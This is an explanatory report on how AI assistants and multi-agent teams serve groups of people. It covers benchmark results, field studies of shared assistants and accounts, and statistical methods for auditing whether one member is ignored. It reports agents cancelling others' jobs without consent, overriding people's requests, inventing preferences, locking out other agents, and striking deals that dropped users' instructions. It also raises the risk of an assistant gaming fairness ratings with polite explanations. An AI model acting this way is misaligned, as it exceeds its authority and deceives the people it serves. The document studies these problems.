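In 25 scenarios, groups of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget for AI jobs. In one, Nadia needs 40 jobs for a launch review on Monday, Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a project that could wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens but have only 100 million. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the highest value possible.

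In three scenarios, four people want fixes merged into a software release before a deadline, but the test machines can't handle them all. Another 24 take place in a fully booked clinic. When an urgent patient calls, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find the displaced patient a new one. Sometimes the patient gives all the facts in one call, and sometimes they arrive over several, perhaps from a relative.

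In the last 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them makes a specific request. The score is the percentage of runs in which the final order or booking honours that request. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

| Task | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
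|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts in several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group bookings | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

With the two GPT models tested on group bookings, the coordinator also honoured the request about twice as often as the team of agents did. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol's team came close to its coordinator when patients gave all the facts at once, scoring 92.8 per cent to the coordinator's 96.8. When the facts were scattered, the team fell to 56.9 per cent, while the coordinator fell only to 92.6.

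Without messages, the Claude teams reached 7 and 2 per cent of the best result on the research budget. In the clinic, though, teams did as well or better without messages for four of the five models, probably because all the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes.

With Qwen3.8-max, the coordinator won in 18 of the 25 budget scenarios and lost in seven. Paliskara and colleagues had to assign a value to each job, but the number of wins barely changed when they tried other values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority. The clinic results may slightly overstate how well the coordinator does, because the researchers had selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

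### Why the separate agents did worse

The research jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop the less important ones before they use up the budget. In larger teams, most agents left this to others. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. The jobs kept running, and the teams spent tokens on work that never finished.

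Some agents acted too freely instead. Any agent could stop any job, and teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 teams did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 teams never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a team judged by total output could come to favour agents that cancel colleagues' work without asking. Sonnet 5 judged whether the jobs' owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

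In group bookings, messages often arrived too late. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and he asks in his notes that the team not spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides are enough. An order that follows his notes costs $91.90, which leaves almost no room for an unwanted extra.

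An agent in these tests sees new messages only when its current turn ends, and it may already have placed the order by then. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, but had it in view when placing the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. The final order met the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs when the agent could see it, and in 19 to 36 per cent when it couldn't.

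Agents also changed one another's entries. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one edit overrode a person's request and left them worse off, for example by adding an item they had declined. In 45 per cent of the Opus 5 runs with such an edit, the request was back in place by checkout. But 13 per cent of completed Opus 5 orders and bookings left somebody out, as did 28 per cent of Sonnet 5's. More than half of the runs with each model contained an unsupported claim about a person, such as an invented preference.

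Late messages can't explain all the failures. Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients with scattered facts in time, and in 80 per cent of those cases at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. The agents often offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness in groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If Femi alone knows that card payments are failing, his agent may not persuade the other agents.

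In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents did much worse than one agent given the same total work, even though each pair shared a goal. CooperBench's documentation reports that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Those models date from 2025, but the results for Opus 5 suggest that newer ones haven't closed the gap.

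### How evenly the benefits fell

A team can score well while one member gets nothing. To measure this, Paliskara and colleagues used Jain's fairness index, which Rajendra Jain and two colleagues proposed in 1984 for shared computer systems. If n people receive amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the index is

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)).

Suppose four members get 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of what they wanted. The sum is 200, and its square is 40,000. The squares of the four numbers add up to 12,000, and four times that is 48,000, so the index is 40,000 ÷ 48,000, or about 0.83. The index is 1 when everyone gets the same amount and 0.25 when only one of the four gets anything. But it is also 1 if all four get just 10 per cent, so it should always appear beside a measure of how much members received.

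In the four-person budget scenarios, Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did, but an even spread isn't always the aim. A plan that follows the researchers' stated priorities could use 99 million tokens to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's runs. Viktor would get about 82 per cent of the value of his runs, and Omar and Rosa would get nothing, for an index of about 0.49. That seems reasonable for one night, since Rosa can wait and Omar has offered to drop jobs. But if Omar's checks come last every night for three months, they will never run.

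Averaging the index over separate decisions can't detect this, and may even favour the less fair rule. The index is 2/3 for a week when Ana and Ben get their morning meeting and Chloe doesn't get her afternoon one, and 1/3 for a week when Chloe gets the afternoon. Majority rule therefore averages 0.67 over 12 weeks, while a rotation that gives Chloe four weeks averages only 0.56. The index calculated once from the final satisfaction counts is 0.67 for majority rule (12, 12 and 0) and 0.93 for the rotation (8, 8 and 4). Paliskara and colleagues calculated it separately for each run, which suits their one-night tests, but a team should calculate it from running totals.

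### Different remedies for different tasks

For the research budget, teams of every size did better with a lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. This comparison somewhat favours the lead, because it was also warned against equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Under the instruction to rank by value, giving someone nothing is "a normal, defensible outcome", so the instruction could make Omar's position permanent.

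Adding only a lead lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 per cent in the hardest software-release scenario. The agents needed an order of priority. Teams using either Claude model averaged 97 per cent across the three scenarios when they had a lead, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last correction at once. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

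In the clinic, the best fix was to instruct agents to try for a same-day appointment before offering anything else, act on what relatives told them, and finish a booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5 teams. Both kinds of team then did better than their coordinators, which hadn't received these instructions.

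Written rules helped less with group bookings. With rules against ordering too early or changing other people's items, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 58 per cent of runs, up from 44 per cent without the rules but still far below the coordinator's 88 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the edits that overrode another person's items were still made before that person's agent had sent any message.

An external check worked better. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request then survived in 73.1 per cent of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3 per cent of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5 and 30.3 per cent when the failed runs were repeated without changes. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference.

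Much of the gap therefore comes from how the agents work together, and a team can narrow it while keeping personal agents. But the researchers found these remedies by studying what had gone wrong in each task, and a household would have to work out its own remedies.

### Whether a personal agent defends its owner

Three of the four tasks reward results for the group, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent stands up for one person. Group bookings test this more directly, but many of the requests are generous. Darius asks for a cheaper meal, and in other scenarios someone offers to pay more than an even share. Honouring such requests is easier than defending a junior member whose wishes require everyone else to give something up. The nine safety-related requests, such as eating early because of medication, are a stronger test, and the coordinator did better on those too.

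In principle, Chloe's own agent could press her case without weighing it against Ana's. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* suggests that current agents do this poorly. In one test, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another agent whose user liked exactly the times its own user disliked. It nearly always booked one, but on average got its user less than half of the available benefit. Instructions to seek the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely helped GPT-4.1. Ana might also win simply because her agent proposes first. The other agent always did so in the scheduling test, and in an earlier marketplace simulation by Microsoft, agents accepted the first proposal up to 93 per cent of the time.

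*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five people an agent each and had the agents schedule five meetings in a row. Each agent could see only its owner's calendar, and moving an appointment carried a penalty. When some appointments had higher penalties than others, the agents scheduled 77 to 84 per cent of their meetings, depending on the model. A simple program that sent everyone's penalties to one organiser scheduled all of them.

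Agents that rarely mentioned burdens could leave their owners worse off. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own burdens or constraints 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for other models. Its owners bore the most avoidable burden, and it was divided most unevenly among them. But Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least about calendars and still divided the burden most evenly. No agent revealed the private reasons behind appointments. However, Zou and colleagues measured fairness only against the least burdensome schedule. If that schedule moved Chloe's appointments every time, following it would still earn a perfect fairness score.

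Personal agents can also create inequality, because some people will have better ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than those represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them, and instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that people with weaker agents lost money in simulated purchases. In a household where one partner pays for a better model, the other could lose a little in every negotiation for months without noticing.

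Agents may also settle a dispute in ways their users never approved. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. Many runs ended with one agent locking out the others, although newer models more often agreed to a truce. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest and the losers dropped their users' instructions. If Chloe's agent made such a deal, she might stop getting her turn without having agreed to it.

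Even a good AI advocate for one member may not change the group's decision. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and a junior who disagreed with them. Some groups had an AI that argued against the majority, some had one that passed on the junior's views, and some had no AI. Across all the groups, 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preferences.

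### What members must trust a coordinator with

A coordinator has its own weaknesses. To arrange Darius's dinner, it can read everyone's health notes, whereas each agent in the team version can read only its owner's. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) tested privacy in more than 300 scenarios with people and their agents. According to its summary, routing communication through one coordinator concentrates the risk of leaks there. An error in the coordinator's memory can also affect every member at once.

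A shared assistant may also decide how to weigh people's wishes without telling them. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, models overwhelmingly left that choice to the users when the users had explicitly kept it, and made it themselves when the users had delegated it. Members should therefore state who chooses the rule. When Cheng and colleagues had one assistant plan group trips, its fairness score fell from about 75 for two travellers to about 35 for six, and most models skipped negotiation even when wishes clearly conflicted.

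For a family or small team whose members trust one another, a shared assistant is the better starting point. If they don't, each member could keep a personal agent and let a coordinator make the final decision under a rule they have all agreed on, much like the budget teams with a lead. Chloe's agent would tell the coordinator how inconvenient a morning meeting is for her, but not that she has a hospital appointment. The coordinator would keep the satisfaction counts, and her agent could check them.

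## Studies of people who share an assistant

An assistant can keep accurate satisfaction counts only if members tell it what they want and when they object. Colleagues and relatives often do neither. They also follow unwritten rules that simulated users don't have, and some of them had no part in choosing the assistant.

### An AI teammate in more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a team that shares an assistant for months. It covers Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The assistant had its own account and took part in each team's chats, documents and bug tracker. Any member could give it a task, and it also acted unprompted, for example by scheduling a meeting or suggesting that two people move a long exchange out of the main chat. Each team's copy had a separate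 memory, and the software kept what members told it privately out of the group chat.

The teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages. In June and July 2026, researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each, deliberately including some who liked the agent and some who didn't. They asked each person about a time the agent had helped and a time it had done harm. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers. Four had used the agent for five months, but eight for a month or less. The researchers all work at Google and some of them built the agent, though the developers didn't choose the participants or analyse the interviews.

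The agent often broke rules that nobody had written down because everyone already knew them. People knew many files in a shared folder were out of date, but the agent treated every file as current and very confidently cited old or speculative notes. In one team, it mistook successive versions of documents for contradictions and added so many comments that developers lost part of a morning to them. In another, it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs.

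One member told colleagues that a poster was going well, and the agent immediately posted a link to it. The member hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet, but the agent had no way of knowing that. An external check on file access would not have stopped the agent, because the poster was in the team's own folder and the agent had permission to read it.

It also misjudged when people disagreed. One participant described how it interrupted lively discussions to offer a meeting between people who were only adding points of view. Another pointed out that such an offer forces colleagues to turn down a meeting with each other that neither wanted. An assistant could cause the same awkwardness by handing a contested decision back to the team too early. If Ana and Chloe are still discussing when to hold the planning meeting, the assistant could wait until it has to book the room before asking them to decide.

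It was often unclear whose instructions counted. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The participant could ask it to respond less often, and it would agree, but the participant had no idea where in its memory the change went. A change like this can affect everyone who shares the assistant. If Ben asks for fewer reminders, Chloe might stop getting ones she relies on without knowing why.

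Participants also disagreed about how the agent should behave. Some trusted it more because it joked and used emojis, while others found this false or unsettling. When an engineering lead told it in public to stop talking, it impressed the lead by writing privately to ask that such criticism be made in private. In another team, a participant was alarmed when it objected privately to a colleague's sarcastic joke. One manager thought an agent might usefully criticise a manager when nobody else dared to, but another participant wanted only human managers to give feedback. Team members can therefore disagree about the assistant's manner too, and whoever writes its standing instructions may decide it for everybody.

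### What members did about it

Some people learned to ignore the agent, and one felt obliged to watch everything it did. One team treated the agent like a new employee, giving it minor tasks in an internal chat where they could correct its mistakes. One participant described discussing hiring decisions out of its sight, and another had set up a private chat without it, partly to keep a sense of autonomy. After the agent began commenting on people's tone, one member felt they had to be positive all the time.

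Reactions like these make an assistant's record of what team members want less reliable. If Chloe complains about morning meetings only in a chat that the assistant can't read, its notes won't include her objection. The record may be least complete for the members who trust the assistant least. Giving it access to more conversations would probably make them avoid it more.

Formal consent didn't prevent resentment. Every member had signed an agreement before the agent joined their team, and teams could list who was willing to receive private messages from it. But one participant didn't remember anyone on the team accepting such messages, and another felt the agent had been "thrust upon us". Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, then give it more freedom as they come to trust it. The interviews make this advice plausible, but nobody compared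 teams that followed it with teams that didn't.

The agent also recovered a design document that a participant had posted and that had been lost in the chat for a month. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, it found this one, and the lead approved it. An assistant could recover a neglected request in the same way, although here the lead had to ask first.

Interviews are good for finding problems that researchers wouldn't have thought to test, and for learning how they arise. Few people designing a simulation would have included a vice-president who receives 16 bug reports, for example. But 17 interviews can't establish how common a problem is. Even a random sample of that size would have about a 17 per cent chance of missing a problem that affects one user in ten. These participants were instead selected for their varied opinions, and they worked at a company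 where people are used to trying new AI systems.

The researchers also spoke to fewer than two people per team on average, so they could seldom compare accounts of the same dispute. They did not count how often the agent carried out each member's requests. If they interviewed only a colleague, they could have missed a member who lost every dispute. The message logs might reveal such a pattern, but the study relied on what people reported.

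### What 58 studies report

Assistants built for one person also affect others. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed research on this from January 2022 to September 2026. They selected 58 studies from more than 4,000 search results and some further searching, and identified 118 distinct cases of risk.

They describe five ways other people become involved. Several people may use one assistant or account. One person's assistant may write to or negotiate with other people. People with separate accounts may depend on the same underlying software, which can mix up their data. A user's emails and documents may contain information about friends or colleagues. Microphones and cameras may pick up people nearby.

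Chen and colleagues sorted the cases into five kinds of risk.

| Risk | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the wrong person | A voice assistant reveals one person's secret to the next person who asks | 52 |
| The assistant misjudges who has authority | It follows a lower-ranking member's instruction over a higher-ranking one's | 21 |
| The assistant confuses speakers or interrupts them | It attaches one person's history to another | 20 |
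| Work for the group goes wrong | A travel plan leaves out one traveller's wishes | 17 |
| Relationships or social settings suffer | People hide what they ask because others may read it | 8 |

These numbers reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so information leaks are not necessarily three times as common as failures in group tasks. Chen and colleagues also excluded 65 papers for not clearly connecting other people's involvement with a risk, so we can't learn from the review how often sharing an assistant goes well.

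The evidence that group plans omit individual preferences is fairly thin. Two of the three main sources, Cheng and colleagues' tests of trip planning and Yang and colleagues' tests of meeting scheduling, used simulated people. In the third, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) built a system to combine several users' preferences, but it missed some users' rules and resolved conflicts inconsistently. Participants wanted to see which preferences it had considered, which it had omitted and how it had resolved conflicts. These studies show that omissions can happen, but not how often they happen in real groups or whether they keep happening to the same person.

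Researchers had built or tested a remedy in only 32 of the 118 cases. In another 70 they only proposed one, and in 16 they recorded none. Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method that reliably turns everyone's preferences into a workable and fair plan.

### Sharing one account

Only six of the 118 cases came from households, compared with 31 from organisations. Some families, friends and colleagues share an assistant by sharing a password. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who did this and interviewed 36, most of them ChatGPT users. In the survey, 45 per cent shared with family, 26 per cent with friends and 23 per cent with coworkers. The interviewees were 15 account owners and 21 people who used someone else's account.

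People who share an account usually hold separate conversations, so the assistant rarely has to choose between their requests. But these people still need rules about reading one another's chats, deleting them and using up a monthly allowance. Some account owners set these rules alone, and one who paid the whole fee claimed the right to delete anything in the account.

Many people avoided discussing rules because they feared an awkward conversation. One owner said that when something bothered them, they pretended it didn't. As a result, people who shared an account could have different ideas of what they had agreed. In one married couple, one partner thought it was fine to read the other's chats, while the other thought even spouses should respect each other's privacy. An assistant that heard no complaint might wrongly conclude that the couple had agreed on a rule.

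Thirty of the 36 people interviewed admitted looking at someone else's conversations. Some were curious, some wanted to learn how others wrote their requests, and some were checking whether anyone else was using the account. People who knew that others could look made their wording more polite, deleted chats or asked private questions from a separate free account. One man asked the shared assistant whether his girlfriend was at fault in an argument. She read the question and asked him why he had put it that way.

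This is another reason to let members state a wish without showing everyone the reason for it. If Chloe knows that Ana can read her messages to the assistant, she may describe a strong objection as a mild preference, and the assistant will underestimate how much the decision matters to her.

Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also suggest that South Korea's collectivist culture shaped how people coordinated. But the couple's contradictory answers are stronger evidence than either partner's answers alone, because they show that people can share an account without agreeing on the rules for using it.

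### The person who sets up the system

Researchers have studied a similar problem in smart homes for longer. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in homes where several people used connected devices such as lights, locks and thermostats. They combined interviews with experience sampling, in which people answer short questions during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. But most participants were installers themselves, which may be one reason they made few complaints about privacy between people living together.

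In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call people who add new functions to the home "pilot users" and people who live with what the pilots set up "passenger users". Pilots often end up with more control, even if nobody intended it, because they know which app controls the heating, have the password, and can change a routine without asking.

A family assistant could widen this gap, because its setup can determine whose calendar it reads, whom it accepts instructions from and what it remembers. If one parent installs it and connects only their own calendar, the assistant may protect that parent's appointments and treat the other parent's evenings as free. Neither parent has to intend this, and the one who set it up may never notice.

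*Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them about how they choose between physical controls, apps and central hubs. When an app or routine failed, people often went back to controlling the device directly. In a smart home, even people who don't manage the system can use a wall switch, but an assistant that plans meals or divides up chores has no obvious equivalent. A household could create one by letting any member pause a decision until the others have seen it.

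Zaidi and colleagues studied owners, so passengers' views are missing from their evidence too. Researchers can reduce this problem by interviewing each person in a household separately, because a passenger may not want to criticise a pilot who is sitting beside them. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships, began with one-to-one interviews with 13 people in shared American homes.

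Studies of families using newer assistants mostly concern parents and children. For *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (2025), Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues interviewed 12 families about using ChatGPT and similar systems, alone and together. They described six kinds of family, from sceptical to independent, which differed partly in how much control parents kept. Chen and colleagues reported that some parents read their children's chat histories, screened their questions or required them to ask permission.

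Parents have a recognised right to make many decisions for their children, so this control doesn't mean an assistant is systematically ignoring a child. It could still make the child less willing to tell the assistant what they want. The right amount of supervision also changes with age, and an assistant that a family sets up for a nine-year-old may apply the same rules when the child is fourteen.

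None of these studies examined a family assistant that makes decisions for months. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), parents and children mostly used AI for direct requests, such as simplifying homework, and only imagined assistants that would act on their own initiative. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on learning at home, describes a system that changed how parents and children took turns in conversation. Some of the other projects it covers only measured technical performance or collected parents' expectations, which are weak evidence of how parents will feel after an assistant has overruled them for a year.

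### Being heard and getting one's way

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 male students a task with a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could do so only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the increase in perceived fairness, so people apparently also value being heard for its own sake.

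Relevant information about the task also raised perceived fairness. This supports having the assistant ask Chloe about the meeting time before it books the room, and explain afterwards why it chose the morning. Both take little time and may help her accept a decision she dislikes. If the team has already made the decision, the assistant should tell her so when it asks for her opinion. The students who spoke too late knew that the goal was already set, so being heard can help even when people know it won't change the result.

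The same effect could hide neglect. Suppose the assistant asks Chloe for her view every week, thanks her, explains its choice and books the morning all 12 times. She might sincerely report that it treats her fairly, even though her satisfaction count stays at zero. An assistant trained to earn high fairness ratings could learn to write kinder explanations without changing any decisions.

Earlier experiments and surveys suggest how a team could notice this. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution that decided it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. Asking only "Is the assistant fair?" could therefore mainly measure how politely it consults people. A team should ask separately whether members had a chance to speak and whether they got a reasonable share of the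 decisions, then compare the answers with the record of outcomes.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld also reviewed 45 groups of participants and found that fair procedures affect people's reactions most when the outcome is poor. A considerate assistant may therefore soften complaints most among members who keep losing. That is useful if they lose under a rule they accepted. But if the assistant has been misreading their messages or forgetting their objections, its considerate manner may delay the complaint that would have exposed the fault.

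We don't know how long this softening would last. The students in the 1990 experiment dealt with one goal and had no history with the person who set it. Chloe would see the same result week after week, and by the third month she might take the assistant's questions as a formality and stop answering. Her silence would then look much like contentment, so the assistant should check with a member who stops objecting after losing repeatedly before it records that they now agree.

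## Measuring whether one member is being ignored

Members who keep losing may stop complaining, so a team also needs to check the assistant's logs for signs that it ignores someone. Bachmann and colleagues ask whether an AI system systematically disregards some people or groups over time, using the example of a chatbot that suggests university courses to school pupils. The chatbot may leave a university out of one answer because it doesn't teach the subject, but a university that does teach suitable courses has a fair complaint if the chatbot keeps omitting it. Bachmann and colleagues report no measurements, but a team can apply the same distinction by counting only decisions in which a member had something to lose.

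### Auditing the log

The auditor first lists every contested decision in a fixed period, such as a quarter. The team should choose the period in advance, because counting only from a member's first defeat to their last can exclude wins on either side and make their record look worse than it was.

The auditor then records what each member wanted, using only messages sent before the outcome, because someone who writes "fine, the morning works" after the assistant has booked the room may just be giving way. It is safer for one person to record the wishes and another to add the outcomes, so that knowing who won can't affect how anyone reads an ambiguous message.

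Next, the auditor sets aside matters that the agreed rule gave to one person. The team must have written this rule down beforehand, because an auditor who decides afterwards that a matter was Dana's to settle could explain away all of Femi's defeats. Yang and colleagues argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can audit, based for example on ownership, delegation or consent. The table shows four log entries for Dana, Priya and Femi.

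| Matter | Wishes before the decision | Who had authority | Outcome | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the weekly call | Dana and Priya: morning; Femi: afternoon | Nobody | Morning | Yes |
| Lunch | All three: the same café | Nobody | That café | No, nobody disagreed |
| Release of card payments | Dana: now; Femi: after more tests | Femi | After more tests | No, Femi's decision |
| Which repair comes first | Dana: shop page; Priya and Femi: refunds | Nobody | Shop page | Yes |

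Finally, the auditor compares each member's wins with what the rule predicts. If the rule is exact, a computer can reapply it to the recorded wishes. For example, the 1/(1 + s) rule gives Chloe the planning meeting in weeks 2, 5, 8 and 11. If the assistant gave her only week 2, the auditor needs no statistics to list the three other weeks she should have won. Probabilities become useful when the rule is looser, such as "find a fair compromise".

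### How many defeats are too many

Suppose the team has grown to eight people, and each should win about half of the contested decisions they take part in. Femi has won 3 of 20. If each decision were a fair coin toss, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Of these, 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 contain three wins or fewer, so the probability of Femi winning three or fewer by chance is about 0.13 per cent.

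The auditor may have noticed Femi only because he had the worst record of the eight. Multiplying the probability by eight allows for this and gives about 1 per cent. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the figure doesn't show the cause. Femi may have asked for things that cost more or broke a policy, so someone should read the 17 decisions he lost.

Milder neglect takes much longer to detect. Suppose Femi's true chance of winning has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing, called 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of decisions it needs is roughly

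n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3))² ≈ 47.

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired power. At one contested decision a week, 47 decisions take most of a year. Allowing for separate tests of eight members raises the number to about 77, or a year and a half. After 20 decisions, even without that allowance, the audit would have about a 42 per cent chance of detecting the problem. A clean result in the first few months is therefore weak evidence that the assistant treats everyone fairly.

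The chance of winning may also vary between decisions. If the rule gave Femi a 50 per cent chance in ten of the 20 decisions and a 25 per cent chance in the other ten, he should expect 7.5 wins, not ten. His chance of winning three or fewer would then be about 2.3 per cent, 18 times as high as if he had a 50 per cent chance in every decision. An auditor who assumed 50 per cent throughout would be too quick to conclude that the assistant was ignoring him.

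These calculations also treat each decision as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the assistant settled only five disputes and applied each result for four weeks, producing the 20 decisions. A member who won 4 of the 20 would then have won one dispute of five. The probability of doing that badly or worse is 19 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if the 20 decisions were independent. The auditor should therefore count a saved note that settles the meeting time for a whole quarter as one decision, while still reporting how many weeks it affected.

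### Dry spells as an early warning

A member's total changes slowly once they have a long record. Suppose Femi wins 10 of the first 20 even contests and then loses every one. By decision 28 he has lost eight in a row, but the probability of winning 10 or fewer out of 28 is still about 9 per cent, too high to cause concern. It doesn't fall below 1 per cent until decision 35. At one decision a week, an alert for eight straight defeats would come seven weeks earlier.

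But fairly treated members also have losing streaks. The table shows how often chance alone would produce one during a year of 52 even contests. The last column assumes that the eight members' results are independent.

| Defeats in a row | Probability for one particular stretch | Chance for one member in a year | Chance for at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 52% |
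| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

A team that treated five straight losses for one member as proof of neglect would almost certainly accuse its assistant wrongly within a year. A losing streak should instead prompt someone to ask the member what happened and check that the assistant recorded their wishes. The team can save the formal test of totals for a few dates fixed in advance, because testing every week would also make false alarms more likely.

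### Checking groups as well as individuals

Two people who usually agree may both lose too often, even if neither has a strong complaint alone. Suppose Priya and Femi wanted the same thing in 20 contested decisions in the team of eight. Under extended justified representation, their joint claim is 20 × 2/8 = 5, so at least one of them should have won five times. Each alone can claim only 20 × 1/8 = 2.5, rounded down to two. If they won three of the 20 decisions, each got more than their individual claim, but together they fell two short of their joint claim.

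*Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking this standard and two weaker ones is coNP-complete, even when every decision has only two options. Once someone names a group that lost out, anyone can quickly confirm the violation, but no known method finds such a group quickly in every large case. The difficulty comes mainly from large numbers of voters. Eight people form only 255 possible groups, which a laptop can check almost instantly, while 20 people form more than a million.

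Teh avoids the search by using a slightly different standard. For each target number of wins, the computer groups together everyone who has fewer. For each decision, it counts how many people in that group backed the group's most popular option. It then adds up these counts and divides the total by the size of the whole team. If the result is above the target, the group has won too little.

Suppose the assistant always chose the morning for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Chloe has no wins, and the others each have at least four. She backed an option in each of the 12 weeks, and 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so the assistant's choices fail the test at targets of one, two and three wins. A target of four is a tie, which Teh's rule still counts as a violation because her count was the same every week. At five she has no claim. By this test, she was therefore owed four wins, the same number that the turn-taking rule would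 have given her.

These checks are harder to compute if the log records how each member ranks the options. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) finds that with ranked preferences, checking most of its standards is coNP-complete even with only three or four options. A team that expects to run these checks should record which options each member would accept, not a full ranking.

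An assistant can fail a proportionality test without having done anything wrong. If the three colleagues knowingly chose majority rule, the audit should report that the assistant followed it and that Chloe won nothing. The team can then decide whether it still wants that rule.

### What the counts leave out

A count gives every decision the same weight. To account for differences in importance, members can mark how much a matter affects them before the assistant decides it, and the auditor can report large and small decisions separately. There will usually be too few large decisions to analyze statistically, so someone should review each one.

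A member who makes few requests can still have a high success rate. If Chloe gets three of her 12 requests in the spring and both of her requests in the summer, her success rate rises from 25 to 100 per cent. The audit should therefore also show how many requests each person made. If the number falls sharply, someone should ask why, since the person may be content, busy or discouraged.

An assistant may be able to draw quiet people back in. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) studied information sharing in 281 groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of groups with a language model as facilitator, 47 per cent with a human facilitator and 39 per cent with none. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. It concerns sharing facts in a single discussion, and someone who has been overruled for months may need more than an invitation to speak.

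Any count based on the assistant's notes misses requests the assistant never recorded. The auditor can compare a sample of the original messages with the notes, and privately ask each member to list two or three requests they remember. If several requests are missing from the notes and most came from the same person, the omissions may matter more than that person's success rate.

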